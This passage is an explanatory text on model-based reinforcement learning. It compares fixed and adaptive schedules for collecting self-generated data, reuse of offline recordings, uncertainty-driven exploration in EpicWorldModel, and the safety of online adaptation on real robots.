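Curiosity-driven exploration collects data wherever the model predicts badly, whether or not the policy would ever go there. Self-generated data comes from running the policy that is being trained, so it covers only the states that policy visits. Chen and colleagues gave their Passive DreamerV3 agents some self-generated data in addition to the million recorded steps from another agent.

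On a fixed schedule, the agent collected 2,000 new steps at regular intervals during a million steps of training:

| Interval between collections | Number of collections | New steps | Compared with the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 steps | 5 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 20,000 steps | 50 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 4,000 steps | 250 | 500,000 | 50% |

The 10 per cent schedule was generally enough to recover the online agent's performance, and it clearly reduced the world-model loss. Ross and Bagnell's iterative method takes a much larger share of its data, half, from the current policy. Even Chen and colleagues' 50 per cent schedule provides only a third of the final data, because the agent adds the new steps to the original million.

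The 1 per cent schedule was less reliable. On some tasks, including those with a hopping robot and a walker, scores fluctuated widely and sometimes fell below those of agents with no new data. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance improved after each collection, then declined as the model overfitted the old recordings during the long wait before the next one. The few new episodes may also have disrupted training because they differed from the rest of the data.

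### An adaptive schedule

Since some tasks need more new data than others, Chen and colleagues also tried collecting it only when the agent seemed to have reached unfamiliar states. Every 5,000 training steps, they ran the policy for four test episodes and calculated

ratio = world-model loss on the test episodes / world-model loss on recorded episodes.

If the ratio was above 1.35, the agent collected another 2,000 steps. Suppose the loss on the recorded data is 2.0 and the four test episodes have losses of 2.1, 2.4, 3.6 and 3.9. Their average is 3.0, so the ratio is 1.5 and the agent collects new data. The buffer grows from 1,000,000 to 1,002,000 steps. If the average test loss falls to 2.6 by the next check, the ratio is 1.3 and the agent collects nothing.

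Across the 31 tasks, this added an average of 5.67 per cent to the original data and performed about as well as the fixed 10 per cent schedule. Since each collection adds 0.2 per cent, agents collected data at an average of about 28 of their 200 checks. The amount added ranged from nothing in two tasks to 20.31 per cent in the image version of Reacher Hard.

A ratio is easier to use across tasks than a fixed loss, because some environments are harder to predict than others. It also cancels some of the error from randomness, as long as the randomness is about equally common in the test episodes and the recordings. But the average can hide occasional failures. If three test episodes have a loss of 2.0 and the fourth has a loss of 4.0, the ratio is only 1.25.

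The agent never collected data in two tasks, including Freeway, where an offline agent had done badly despite a low world-model loss. The adaptive schedule may therefore have missed a task where new data would have helped.

The exact threshold mattered less. In tests on three tasks, a threshold of 1.2 increased the new data to about 10 per cent without significantly improving performance. Training was less stable with a threshold of 2.0. A threshold of 1.65 worked about as well as 1.35 with less data, but Chen and colleagues chose the lower value in case other tasks were harder.

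### Are the test episodes free?

The adaptive schedule is not fully offline, because every check runs the policy in the real environment. Chen and colleagues do not count these test episodes in the 5.67 per cent, which includes only the steps the agent adds to its data.

The uncounted steps can far outnumber the counted ones. In the maze and cheetah tasks, an episode lasts 500 steps, so a check of four episodes takes 2,000 steps, as many as the agent collects when the ratio is too high. 200 checks would take 400,000 steps, or 40 per cent of the original data. The fixed 10 per cent schedule needs 100,000 steps in total and no checks.

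On a robot that acts 20 times per second, the fixed schedule would take about 83 minutes of movement. The adaptive schedule would take about 47 minutes to collect its data and more than five and a half hours to run its checks. The adaptive schedule therefore needs less storage and training data, but it may need far more interaction. It would make sense to keep the test episodes from these checks as training data, since the robot has already produced them.

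Chen and colleagues point out that less frequent checks would reduce the number of steps spent on testing. With one check every 50,000 steps, the test episodes would take only 40,000 steps. But unless the agent collected more data each time, it could then add at most 4 per cent of new data, less than it needed on average. A warning signal that works without real test episodes, such as the round-trip error in imagined rollouts, might avoid this trade-off, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

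### Why broad recordings may not speed up later learning

Chen and colleagues' agents kept all their old data while they collected more. Other methods train a world model on offline data, then discard that data before the agent starts learning online. Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data* that this approach often doesn't speed up online learning, even when the offline dataset is large and varied.

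Zhao and colleagues pretrained Dreamer-type world models with 280 million parameters, then let agents learn individual tasks online. Their pretraining dataset contained 60,000 episodes from six kinds of simulated robot, with no rewards. Curiosity-driven agents produced 10,000 of the episodes, and trained robot-arm agents produced the other 50,000, with varying amounts of noise added to their actions.

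Pretraining alone helped on the walker's running task, where the data came from exploratory agents, but did not work well on the robot-arm tasks, where Zhao and colleagues describe the data as relatively narrow. A dataset can therefore be broad overall but poorly cover the states that matter for one task.

Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. The model can be inaccurate in new states the agent reaches. The agent's early online experience may also be narrow, and training on it alone makes the model forget what it had learned. Finally, imagined rollouts start from states in the online data, so the policy rarely trains on promising states the agent has not yet reached.

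Their solution compares the first image of each old episode with the first images from the new task, retrieves the most similar episodes and mixes them into training. This retrains the model on relevant dynamics and provides more starting points for imagined rollouts. A second policy learns to imitate the retrieved episodes and takes control for random stretches of some new episodes, which brings the agent to useful states sooner.

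After 150,000 online steps, the full method achieved almost twice the total score of agents that started from scratch, across 72 tasks. Its scores at that point matched those the other agents reached after 500,000 steps on the DeepMind Control Suite tasks and after a million steps on the robot-arm tasks. Since the agents that started from scratch had no access to the recordings, this comparison measures the combined value of the data and the method. In separate tests on a few tasks, reusing old episodes and imitating them improved on pretraining alone, especially where rewards were hard to find.

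### When the missing information is in the environment

More training data can't tell an agent what is behind a particular closed door. Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, study this problem with a robot that has to find a fridge in an unfamiliar kitchen. A model that predicts only one future may place the fridge where it usually stood in the training data. EpicWorldModel instead generates several possible futures, and its planner minimizes

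distance from the predicted states to the goal − β × variance between the predictions.

With β = 0, the planner only tries to reach the goal. A positive β also gives it a reason to look at places where the model is uncertain. The model learned from 500 human demonstrations, and Feng and colleagues grouped the test episodes by how much of the goal the robot could see at the start:

| Visible part of the goal | Successes without the bonus | Successes with β = 0.1 |
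|---|---|---|
| Less than 50% | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 50–80% | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 80–95% | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| At least 95% | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

The bonus helped most when the goal was hidden and may have distracted the agent when the goal was visible, though the numbers are small. Most of the overall improvement came from predicting several futures. LeWorldModel, which predicts one, succeeded in 13 of the 39 episodes, compared with 29 for EpicWorldModel without the bonus and 31 with it.

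Even a perfect model would be uncertain about a fridge that the robot has not seen yet, so the variance here does not necessarily indicate a gap in the training data. It is useful for deciding where to look but, as with the coin, it is a poor guide to what data to collect.

### Learning on real machines

A robot can also use a warning signal to decide when to start learning again. Domberg and Schildbach had DreamerV3 agents resume training when their prediction error moved more than three standard deviations from its recent average. A simulated four-legged robot with a weakened leg recovered a stable walk after about four minutes on average, although one run never stabilized. A physical model car that had trained only in simulation took about eight minutes to drive stably and roughly half an hour to match its reward in simulation.

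These agents discarded their old recordings when they started to adapt, while Zhao and colleagues' agents reused theirs. Both choices make sense. Old recordings preserve useful knowledge if the environment has not changed, but if a tyre has lost its grip, an agent trained on them learns to take corners too fast.

During its first minutes on the real track, the car often drove too close to the walls and eventually crashed. Such crashes are acceptable for a small model car in a laboratory, but a full-sized car could injure someone. Domberg and Schildbach note that a reinforcement-learning agent usually has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, and they suggest that a separate controller could block dangerous actions.

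Curiosity adds a further risk because it sends the robot where its model is least reliable. The model's safety predictions are likely to be unreliable there too, so the robot can't rely on them to decide whether an experiment is safe. Fixed limits on speed, force and position don't depend on the model, but they keep some states out of the data.

How much a robot should explore depends on what happens if it stops. Domberg and Schildbach compare an inspection robot with a damaged joint to a rover stuck on another planet. The inspection robot may need to learn only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic. Nobody can repair the rover, so it may have to keep experimenting even if that causes more damage.
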